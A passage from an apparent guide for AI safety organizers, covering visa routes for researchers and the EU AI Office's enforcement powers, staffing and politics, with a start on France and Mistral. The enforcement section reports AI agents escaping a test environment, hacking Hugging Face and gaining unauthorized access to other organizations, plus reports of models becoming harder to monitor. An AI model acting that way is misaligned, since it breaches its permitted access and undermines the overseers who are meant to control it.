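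The factor of six probably overstates the effect of moving. A teenager who is set on a research career is more likely both to emigrate and to publish, and an olympiad score doesn't measure determination. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) deals with this problem by comparing foreign Fulbright students with similar foreign students who were free to stay in the United States. A visa rule requires the Fulbright students to leave after their studies, however ambitious they are. Living outside the United States reduced the output of scientists from poorer countries, but not noticeably that of scientists from rich ones, which suggests that researchers from poorer countries have much more to gain by moving.

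The effect on the people left behind is less clear. *The Global Race for Talent* (Prato, 2025) found that inventors who moved between the EU and the United States, mostly westward, patented 33% more a year afterwards, and their former collaborators at home patented 16% more. But *Brain Drain or Brain Bank?* (Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues, 2011), a study of Indian patents, found that emigration on average reduced access to knowledge for inventors who stayed in India. Contacts abroad helped mainly with the most important inventions.

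These averages don't capture how much a new safety community loses when one of its few supervisors leaves. Before a supervisor leaves, while they still feel some obligation, an organizer should ask them to keep supervising one project a year from abroad.

India keeps more of its AI researchers than it used to. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that almost all NeurIPS conference authors with Indian undergraduate degrees worked abroad in 2019, but a fifth worked in India in 2022. American visa policy may have strengthened this trend since then. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the large employers expanding in India as US visas become harder to get, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

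### Moving to the United States

The usual US work visa for a foreign researcher is the H-1B, which the employer applies for. Most employers first have to enter the worker in a lottery in March, and those selected can start in October. Universities and nonprofit or government research organizations are "cap-exempt", so they can skip the lottery and apply at any time of year.

About 35% of entrants won a place in the H-1B visa lottery held in 2025, according to the visa company Alma. Highly paid workers now have a better chance than entry-level ones, under a rule described in the law firm Akin's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* (2025). The government estimated that the chance would fall to about 15% at the lowest of four pay levels.

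An H-1B normally costs the employer $2,000 to $5,000 in fees. In September 2025, President Trump proclaimed an additional fee of $100,000, which nobody currently has to pay. A federal court in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. The immigration service stopped collecting it in July but planned to resume if the court's order was lifted, according to AILA (2026), the immigration lawyers' association. In September, Trump extended the proclamation for a year, and a second court blocked it twelve days later. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* listed the fee as suspended in late November. The law firm Fredrikson does not expect a final ruling from the appeals court until 2027.

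Meanwhile, the government has proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which would affect different people:

| | $100,000 fee (proclaimed 2025) | $103,265 fee (proposed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers already in the US, such as recent graduates | Mostly exempt | Covered if they need a place in the lottery |
| New workers coming from abroad | Covered | Covered if they need a place in the lottery |
| Universities and nonprofit research organizations | Covered | Exempt |
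| Status in late November 2026 | Suspended while courts consider it | Not final |

The new fee, if adopted, will apply to petitions filed in 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, which expects legal challenges. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2026), warns that nonprofit status alone would not exempt an employer. A safety organization would have to qualify as cap-exempt, which is plausible for a research institute but unlikely for a group that mainly runs courses or lobbies. For a small employer that doesn't qualify, the fee would cost as much as a junior researcher's annual salary.

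The new fee would also close off the common path of taking an American degree and then finding a sponsor. The 2025 fee largely spared these graduates, but Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) warns its students that the new one would affect them. The Department of Homeland Security's proposal, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), explicitly includes people with American advanced degrees, who have extra places reserved in the lottery.

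The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no lottery or annual limit. The authorities approved 91% of petitions in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to DeBara's *O‑1 Visa Approval Rate*. This rate is a poor guide to a beginner's chances, because lawyers discourage people with weak records from applying, and it also covers artists and athletes. Applicants need evidence such as awards, press coverage and letters from experts. Espinoza Jaen reports in *How Many O‑1 Visas Are Issued Per Year?* that officials asked for more evidence in nearly a quarter of cases. Normal processing takes about 14.5 months, but employers can pay $2,965 for an answer within 15 business days.

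Visiting researchers often use a J-1 exchange visa, which avoids the H-1B lottery and fees. The host has to be an approved sponsor, usually a university. A research scholar can stay for up to five years, as the law firm Wolfsdorf Rosenthal explains in *DHS Establishes Fixed Admission Periods for J-1 Exchange Visitors*. A 2026 government rule would have limited each admission to four years, but a court threw it out on 16 November, according to NAFSA (2026), an association for international education. The government could still appeal.

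Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card, for example if a government paid for their exchange. Researchers should check whether this applies to them before accepting a J-1 position, since a waiver can take months. The rule helps the community at home by bringing back trained researchers who might otherwise have stayed abroad.

### Moving to Britain or the EU

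Since Brexit, a researcher from Prague has needed a visa to work in London but can still move freely to Berlin or Paris. The standard British route is the Skilled Worker visa. The employer needs a sponsor license, which many small nonprofits lack. It must also pay a minimum salary, which the government raised to £41,700 for most jobs in July 2025. Since January 2026, new applicants have also had to meet a higher standard of English.

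The Global Talent visa is more attractive because its holders can change jobs or work for themselves. Most applicants need an endorsement from a recognized body, but there are fast tracks for researchers. Capital Law's *Global Talent Visa Update* describes one for people who make a critical contribution to work funded by a qualifying grant at an approved organization. The government announced in 2026 that it would add more than 100 organizations to the route. Another fast track now covers all PhD-level research jobs at approved institutions, according to EIG Law's *UK Expands Global Talent Visa to More Companies*. Someone with few publications can therefore get the visa more easily through a postdoctoral job at a British university than through a job at an unapproved nonprofit.

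The application costs £766 in total, according to the April 2026 fee table from the Home Office (2026). Applicants also pay a healthcare surcharge, usually £1,035 for each year of the visa, so a three-year visa usually costs £3,871. In January, Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026) reported that the government plans to refund visa fees for some AI academics.

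Recent graduates of leading foreign universities can move to the UK without a job offer on a High Potential Individual visa. The visa costs £3,202 for two years at the rates in the government's guide *High Potential Individual (HPI) visa*, which predate the 2026 fee tables. The list of eligible universities is based on world rankings, so it includes few in middle-income countries.

Other changes could also affect safety fellowships and their alumni. Britain intends to open an exchange scheme to AI companies, which could then host foreign researchers and interns for up to two years, according to the law firm BAL (2026). But the government also plans to make most visa holders wait ten years for permanent residence instead of five. Foreign students who finish a British bachelor's or master's degree will get 18 months to look for work if they apply from January 2027, down from two years, according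 to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

EU law offers researchers from outside the EU a simpler route, though only through a research organization. The host signs an agreement describing the project and the researcher's pay. Officials then have 90 days to decide on a permit, or 60 if they have already approved the host. A permit holder can do research in other EU countries for up to 180 days in any 360-day period, and can stay for at least nine months after the project to look for work or start a company. Denmark and Ireland have their own rules.

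Companies and think tanks that don't count as research organizations can use the EU Blue Card. It requires a contract for at least six months and a minimum salary, which each country sets at between 1 and 1.6 times its national average. A young nonprofit may not pay that much. The AI Office normally hires only EU citizens, so neither permit helps with a job there.

### Taking a job at home

A researcher who stays can look for work at a university, regulator, ministry or company, or persuade the local group to create a job. Staying avoids the cost and delay of a visa, and the community keeps a future supervisor. The main difficulty is that the job may not exist yet, and if an organizer has to raise a grant for it, that can take several months.

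Many local jobs also involve only some safety work. A lecturer may have to teach databases for most of the week, and a civil servant may spend a year on procurement before the ministry considers advanced AI. Such a job is usually worth taking if it comes with a permanent contract or real influence over a decision. A job with neither is hard to justify when the person could do safety work full time for a foreign employer without moving.

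People who stay should still visit a hub regularly. Two visits a year, of perhaps three weeks each, cost far less than a move. Visitor visas generally allow conferences and meetings but not a job, so the host should check the rules before giving a visitor any work.

### Working remotely

A foreign employer can hire someone remotely in three ways. It can pay them as a contractor, which is quick but leaves them without sick pay and may break local law if they really work as an employee. It can use an "employer of record", a company that employs them locally on its behalf, typically for about $600 a month. Or it can open a local branch, which makes sense only for a team. After a year, the employer may also be able to transfer a manager or specialist from the branch to the United States on an L-1 visa, which has no lottery.

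Fellowships that accept remote participants often restrict where they can live. Anthropic's fellowship accepted remote participants in its 2025 calls, but they had to live in the United States, Britain or Canada and already have the right to work there. MATS holds its main program in person in Berkeley and London. Applicants should ask early whether a program can sponsor a visa or move them to its other site, because a few weeks between acceptance and arrival may not be enough to arrange either.

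Fully online programs are open to many more people, including those who can't travel. Besides the AI Safety Camp, they include SPAR, which pairs beginners with mentors for part-time research projects. The camp has unusually good cost figures, from a 2024 assessment that its organizers commissioned from Arb Research. Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. That is about the same range as the higher estimates for a residential bootcamp, so on these numbers the online format doesn't save much money per new researcher.

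Distributed hackathons, such as those run by Apart Research, are a lighter option. Teams work on a problem for a weekend, online or at local sites, and Apart invites some of them to develop their projects further. A local group needs little more than a room and some food to host a site, and Apart supplies the topic and judges. Teams rarely finish research in a weekend, and few students stayed involved after the French hackathons. Hackathons mainly help an organizer see who works well with others.

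A more basic weakness of remote research is that teams spread across cities have been less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. Lin, Frey and Wu found this in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), a study of 20 million research papers and 4 million patents from the past half century. They also found that the distant members of these teams tended to do technical tasks instead of helping to develop the ideas. A remote safety researcher can easily end up running experiments for someone in Berkeley without learning how to choose them. A remote employee should therefore ask for a regular part in deciding what the team does next.

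Other limits depend on the job:

- Computing power is the easiest to solve, since an employer can rent it anywhere. Independent researchers need a grant that covers it.
- Companies may not allow access to unreleased models or sensitive internal data from another country, even for their own staff.
- Government work can require security clearance. For Britain's standard check for access to secret material, applicants normally need about five years' residence in the country.

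Remote workers can regain some of the in-person contact they miss by sharing an office with other safety researchers in their city. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* suggests that local centers could house whole teams from organizations based elsewhere. Three colleagues in the same room would also influence the team abroad more easily than one person on a video call would.

### One researcher's options

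The table compares paths for a hypothetical 27-year-old in Medellín, Colombia, in December 2026. She has a Colombian master's degree in computer science, one workshop paper and good English. The table assumes that she already has a job offer on each path, although getting one would be the hardest step on most of them. The waits are rough estimates, except for the lottery's fixed dates, and the costs exclude flights and housing.

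| Path | Visa or hiring cost | Wait | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company, H-1B | $2,000–5,000, or over $105,000 with the proposed fee | At least 10 months | About an 85% chance of losing the lottery at entry-level pay |
| US university, H-1B | $2,000–5,000, plus $100,000 if the suspended fee returns | 3–6 months | The fee returns before she arrives |
| US employer, O-1 | $2,965 for a fast decision, plus other fees and a lawyer | 3–5 months | Her record is too thin |
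| British university, Global Talent | £3,871 for three years | 2–4 months | Her job doesn't qualify for a fast track |
| EU university, researcher permit | A few hundred euros | 3–5 months | The project's funding ends |
| Employer in Medellín | None | 1 month | Little supervision, or a grant that isn't renewed |
| Remote from Medellín | About $7,200 a year | 1 month | She learns little beyond running experiments |

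Suppose she wants the job at the US company and does no safety work until she gets a visa. With a 15% chance in each lottery, she would have a 39% chance of winning at least once in three years. But she would work only six months of those three years on average, because she would probably lose the first lottery and couldn't start until October even if she won. With a remote job, she would work 35 months. To get as much done in the American job over the same three years, she would have to be about six times as productive there, which is the top of the range in the olympiad study.

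She can avoid that choice by working remotely for the company while it enters her in the lottery each March. Each entry costs the company $215, and it should decide beforehand whether it would pay the proposed fee if she won. In the meantime, she could publish enough to have a realistic chance at an O-1 or a research job in Europe.

If the British or EU university offered good supervision, she should probably take that job now. The wait is short, the evidence suggests that moving helps people from her country, and working alone hurts a beginner more than an experienced researcher. The job in Medellín would be the better choice if it came with a capable supervisor or let her influence a decision there that nobody else was working on.

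## Working beside the regulator in Brussels

Brussels has a regulator that can order a leading AI company to open a model to inspection, although no such company is based there. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, including those in San Francisco. The British institute has more staff and a bigger budget, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

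Until August 2026, the EU also depended on the companies' consent. The Next Web reported that the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos before the company agreed in June. OpenAI approached the Commission on its own initiative, while The Decoder described cooperation with Anthropic as more difficult.

### What the Office can demand

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that may pose "systemic risks", meaning harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such risks in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also notify the AI Office, test the model (including by red-teaming), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts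 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks. Safety researchers have worked on loss of control for years, and few other laws mention it.

These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only help companies comply. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

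The Commission can also fine a company for obstruction alone. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that this covers refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Commission can interview a company's staff, and people who work with AI providers can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. As a last resort, the Commission can take a model off the EU market.

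### How outsiders helped write the Code of Practice

The Act leaves many details open. For example, it requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. Under the Code of Practice, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code also requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks, including loss of control.

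The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and Daniel Privitera, who founded the KIRA Center in Berlin, was a vice-chair. About a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups could comment on successive drafts. The Code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and came out that July.

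A small group with detailed comments could therefore influence a text that OpenAI and Google would later have to apply. Those companies could comment too, and they had far more lawyers. Signing is also voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

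### The Office's staff

The Commission has published enough figures to follow the Office's growth:

| Date | Whole Office | AI safety unit | Regulation and compliance unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not published | Not published |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 | Not published |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 |
| Planned for 2027 | About 40 more contract posts | Shared between the two units | Shared between the two units |

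The 2025 figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which also reported a plan to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year, bringing the total to about 160. Seven months after that deadline, the Office had 145, so either hiring fell behind or departures offset some of it.

Only about half of the staff work in the two units that enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The others work on areas such as robotics, health and innovation. News reports give very different figures for the size of the enforcement team because they count different units. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counted one unit, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gave a total of 71 people for both.

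The new posts have also caused confusion. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 additional people as if they were about to start work. Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. They are probably the "approximately 40" posts that the Commission advertised. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027.

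Critics have asked for many more staff. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the two units. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Neither number is easy to test, because the workload depends on how many companies cooperate. But investigating even one that doesn't could occupy lawyers and engineers for months.

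### Brussels and London as employers

The British AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025. About 90 of them were technical, which is more than the total staff of the AI Office's two enforcement units today. The institute's initial funding was more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) that Transformer cites.

Pay is part of the difference. Transformer found that AI Office salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with very little tax. That is good pay for an academic, but technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's pay scales allow few exceptions, while the British institute has been able to pay more than civil servants normally earn.

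London's institute also hires faster and from a larger pool. It accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs and avoids much of the usual bureaucracy. AI Office staff have to be EU citizens, and hiring takes several months. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy work at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

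The two most important vacancies of 2025 took even longer to fill. The AI safety unit had no head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission had received dozens by the following May, but it didn't announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the end of July 2026. Both posts were empty while the outside experts were drafting the Code.

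CFG's Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that appointing an insider as lead scientific adviser would make it harder to attract other scientists. The job went to an outside scientist, Alessandro Abate, as they had wanted, about 19 months after applications closed. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* shows that his research on proving that automated systems behave safely is close to the Office's needs. Delescluse, by contrast, has two decades of experience in digital policy.

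### Applying for a job at the AI Office

The posts planned for 2027 show what an applicant has to do. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications from four kinds of people:

- Technology specialists evaluate models and investigate companies. The ten specialties include AI safety (red-teaming, interpretability and alignment), security, forecasting, and risks such as loss of control.
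- Legal officers need a master's degree in law and two years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. The experience has to include hands-on compliance or investigation work.
- Operations specialists keep track of the companies under supervision, sort incoming messages and notice missed deadlines.
- Paralegals manage case files and help to prepare evidence. They need a relevant diploma and two years' experience.

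Applicants for the technical posts needed EU citizenship, a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. English is an official language, so an engineer who spoke fluent Estonian and good English would meet the language requirement, but an Irish applicant who spoke only English wouldn't.

She first had to complete an online form by midday on 8 September 2026 and choose one profile. She also had to register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, but didn't have to take its tests yet. Whenever a post opens, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches. It may then invite her to an interview, to the multiple-choice tests for contract staff (called CAST), or to both. She must pass the tests before the Commission can hire her, but passing them doesn't guarantee a job.

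If she succeeds, she'll get a one-year contract in Brussels, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. The posts are spread over 2027, so she could wait from four months to more than fifteen after the deadline. The Commission can also postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. She should keep her present job and continue applying elsewhere.

Local safety groups can easily help with much of this. EPSO accepts registrations for contract posts all year, so members can register before the next call opens and practice the tests together. Members from small EU countries may even have an advantage. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission feels political pressure to hire from all 27 member states, though no formal rule seems to require it. That pressure slows recruitment, but it could help a good Estonian candidate who would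 be one of hundreds of applicants in London.

Beginners will struggle to get these posts. The call sets no minimum years of experience for technology specialists, but the posts are meant for people who can already evaluate models or run complex projects. Someone who has just finished a bootcamp would do better to start at a think tank or a national regulator. An experienced project manager with no safety background is a more realistic candidate than many safety students, because the operations posts call for that experience.

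### Other ways to influence enforcement

People can also influence the Office without working there:

| Route | Who can use it | What it can influence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints | Questions to companies, evaluations, warnings about systemic risks | Next regular appointments not due until mid-2028 |
| Advisory Forum | Companies and civil-society groups | Advice on applying the whole Act | Advanced AI competes with many other topics |
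| Standards committee | Experts who join through a national standards body | Technical standards that may replace the Code | Slow and often unpaid |
| Evaluation contract | Research groups, often in a consortium | The tests that the Office uses | Pays only for a defined task |
| Think tank | Anyone with the right skills and permission to work | Laws, budgets and public debate | No access to confidential evidence |

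The Scientific Panel gives outsiders the closest view of enforcement. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity, so they can keep their jobs and live outside Brussels. The University of Cambridge announced that several members, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, have ties to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The panel can therefore draw on experts from one of Britain's safety communities whom the Office would struggle to hire.

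The scientific panel's members held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, on 9 October. They then contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel is now planning its own work on evaluations, loss of control, manipulation, cyber risk and weapons of mass destruction.

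The Advisory Forum represents interests rather than scientific expertise. Uuk reported that in November 2026 it elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and one from a Portuguese AI company. It was considering AI companions or AI agents as its next subject. A safety group with a seat could argue for agents, but it would need allies among consumer and digital rights groups, which have other priorities.

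Standards committees attract less attention, but their work can last longer than a campaign. Companies can rely on the Code of Practice only until the EU adopts a formal standard for the same duties. The main European committee on AI standards has so far worked mostly on high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants. The EU has postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027. Standards are one of SaferAI's specialties. Progress on them takes years, and large companies can afford to send someone to every meeting.

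Evaluation contracts suit research groups better. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has also put out a tender for technical help with AI safety, and one part covers AI agents. CeSIA belongs to a consortium that works on harmful manipulation for the Office. Such a contract helps a small organization see closely what regulators need, but a group that also criticizes the Office should publish the contract's terms.

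### The think tanks

Brussels think tanks do some of the work that the Office lacks the time or freedom to do. CFG compares the AI institutes' budgets and recruitment, which helps it argue for changes at the Office. Interface, a European technology policy think tank, studies where AI specialists live and work. Its researcher Siddhi Pal told Transformer that the pool of European AI experts is very small, and that many prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. Higher pay alone might therefore not be enough to fill the Office's jobs.

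The Future of Life Institute's Brussels team publishes a newsletter on the AI Act every two weeks. It is useful even to people who disagree with the institute, because official documents, paywalled news and legal commentary are otherwise scattered over dozens of sites. Uuk also discussed gaps in Europe's safeguards with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Fines under the AI Act don't compensate people harmed by AI agents, and in the same podcast Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argued for new liability rules after the Commission withdrew an earlier proposal.

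Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, while the organization campaigns publicly for stronger enforcement. The two roles are compatible as long as panel members serve as individuals and keep confidential information to themselves. But companies could easily complain of a conflict of interest, so Moës would be wise to stay out of the organization's campaigns on any case the panel is advising on.

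These organizations may have few entry-level jobs for newcomers to Brussels. Each needs people who can read a legal text closely and explain a technical problem to an official in two pages. A year working in a national parliament or ministry is good preparation, and gives the newcomer contacts in a member state, which has a say in the EU's laws and budget.

### Enforcement so far

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

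Most of the requests seem to have been about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, but questioned only some developers of the most advanced models about safety. It asked those developers how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen said some companies received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

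Two incidents from that summer soon became the main test. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three other organizations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, says the Commission later sent formal requests for information because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

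Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The models escaped during testing, but many of the Act's duties depend on a company putting a model on the EU market. A company could argue that the law doesn't cover internal tests. The Commission could reply that a company that intends to sell a model in Europe has to manage the model's risks throughout development. If the companies won that argument, the Office would have little power over a dangerous model until its release, which may be too late to prevent a loss of control.

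By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details about the two incidents and about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Monitoring matters beyond these incidents because the Code relies on companies to notice when their models misbehave.

All of these known enforcement steps consist of asking questions. It is debatable whether that is too little after four months. An investigation has to start with evidence, and a fine that a court later overturned would do the Office lasting damage. But in July, researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind that appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years and advised the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

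In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, with fines or removal from the market. They also asked for more capacity to check what companies report, and for EU support for a Canadian proposal to create an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The letter is too recent to have had a visible effect, but its demands are specific enough for anyone to check in a year whether the EU has met them.

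Members of the European Parliament have also criticized the Office's capacity. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries can't compete with the industry's. After news of Mythos, the Polish member Piotr Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen replied that over 40 people worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency could help. She added that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary.

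That reply answered Müller's first question better than the second, because the number of people with technical backgrounds doesn't show whether they could test a frontier model without the developer's help. An ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen joined the criticism in the autumn, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Virkkunen said that the Commission would keep enforcing the rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies.

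A large fine would be politically risky even with more staff. In July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, and President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". A frontier AI company could expect similar support from Washington. The Commission would also have to deal with France, which tried to weaken the rules for general-purpose models before the Act passed.

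### Whether the Office drains civil society

The AI Office often needs the same people whom safety organizations most need to keep. Its early recruits included Jan Brauner, who had worked at Oxford and the research organization RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. 80,000 Hours counted roughly 500 people working in policy, governance and advocacy worldwide. Forty new posts equal 8% of that total, and a much larger share of the Europeans in it.

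The real loss will be smaller, because the Office is also looking for competition lawyers, software engineers and people who can manage case files, most of whom have never worked for a safety organization. Hiring them would bring new people into the field, much as a good training program does, and the Office would pay for it with public money.

Losing two employees to the Commission would be serious for a think tank of five, even if both did more good as officials. They could no longer criticize the Commission freely, supervise the think tank's junior researchers or sign an open letter, and replacing them might take most of a year. Funders can reduce the damage by paying for a junior researcher to work alongside each senior one before the senior one leaves. That costs more at first, but it also adds to the small number of people who could supervise others.

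The short contracts may eventually help. Someone who starts in 2027 has to leave the contract post by 2033, and could then take knowledge of real investigations to a university, a think tank or a new safety group in Tallinn. They could also join an AI company, which would probably pay more. Safety organizations will have a better chance of getting these people back if they stay in touch and have a paid job ready when the contract ends.

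For now, the Office probably strengthens civil society more than it weakens it. Before August 2026, a European group that found a dangerous flaw in a frontier model could publish its findings and hope the company would respond. It can now take them to officials who can demand an answer, but this works only if enough officials have the time and skill to understand the evidence. A group that loses a good researcher to the Office therefore loses some capacity, but its remaining work becomes more useful.

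## Arguing for safety in France, where the state backs a national AI company

The AI company Mistral is France's national champion, meaning a domestic company that a government supports as a matter of industrial policy. A safety group in Paris therefore has to persuade a government that badly wants Mistral to succeed, while a group in Brussels can take its evidence to a regulator whose job is to question AI companies.

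### Mistral and the AI Act

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and two researchers from Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Two months later, before it had a product, it raised €105 million from investors that included Bpifrance, the state investment bank. By September 2025, investors valued the company at €11.7 billion.

The state is also a customer. In June, the CEA, a public research organization best known for nuclear energy, renewed an agreement to provide its 22,000 staff with an assistant built on Mistral's models (CEA, 2026). *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that in the same month the government barred civil servants from using tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model instead.

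France's support for Mistral nearly changed the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated uses of AI, such as software for selecting job applicants. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models themselves. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed making rules for these models binding. They proposed that developers follow a code of conduct and publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first.

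The French government argued that strict rules would hurt young European companies more than American ones, which were already ahead and could afford the lawyers. Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. Without a European supplier, French companies and ministries would also depend on the United States for a basic technology. The third reason was that Mistral published its models' parameters for anyone to download, and a developer that does this can't monitor how people use the model afterwards. The government therefore preferred to regulate how models were used.

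Critics replied that every product built on a flawed model inherits the flaw, and that the small companies selling these products usually can't inspect or repair the model. Exempting the developer would move the burden to thousands of smaller European businesses. The strictest duties would have applied only to the largest models, nearly all of them American in 2023, so weaker rules would mainly have helped OpenAI and Google. Safety groups drew the opposite conclusion from openness, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its parameters are public. CeSIA, the French safety center, worried about misuse and about models that might copy themselves without human help.

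Mistral's ties to a former minister made the government's case look worse. Cédric O, digital minister until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it. In June 2023, he helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 European executives criticized the draft law.

The binding rules survived in the compromise of December 2023, which exempted open models from some of the documentation duties unless they posed systemic risks. France accepted the law in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral released its best model without publishing the parameters and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Members of the European Parliament who had heard a lot about independence and openness complained that they had been misled.

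France was right that paperwork is a relatively heavier burden for a company of a few dozen people. Although Mensch joined other executives in July 2025 in asking the EU to postpone much of the AI Act for two years, Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month, so it evidently found the final rules bearable. A safety group that hears the competitiveness argument again could ask which duty Mistral has been unable to meet.

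### The Paris AI Action Summit

France showed its priorities when it hosted the third international AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It called the meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that "action" meant adopting AI and that Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries.

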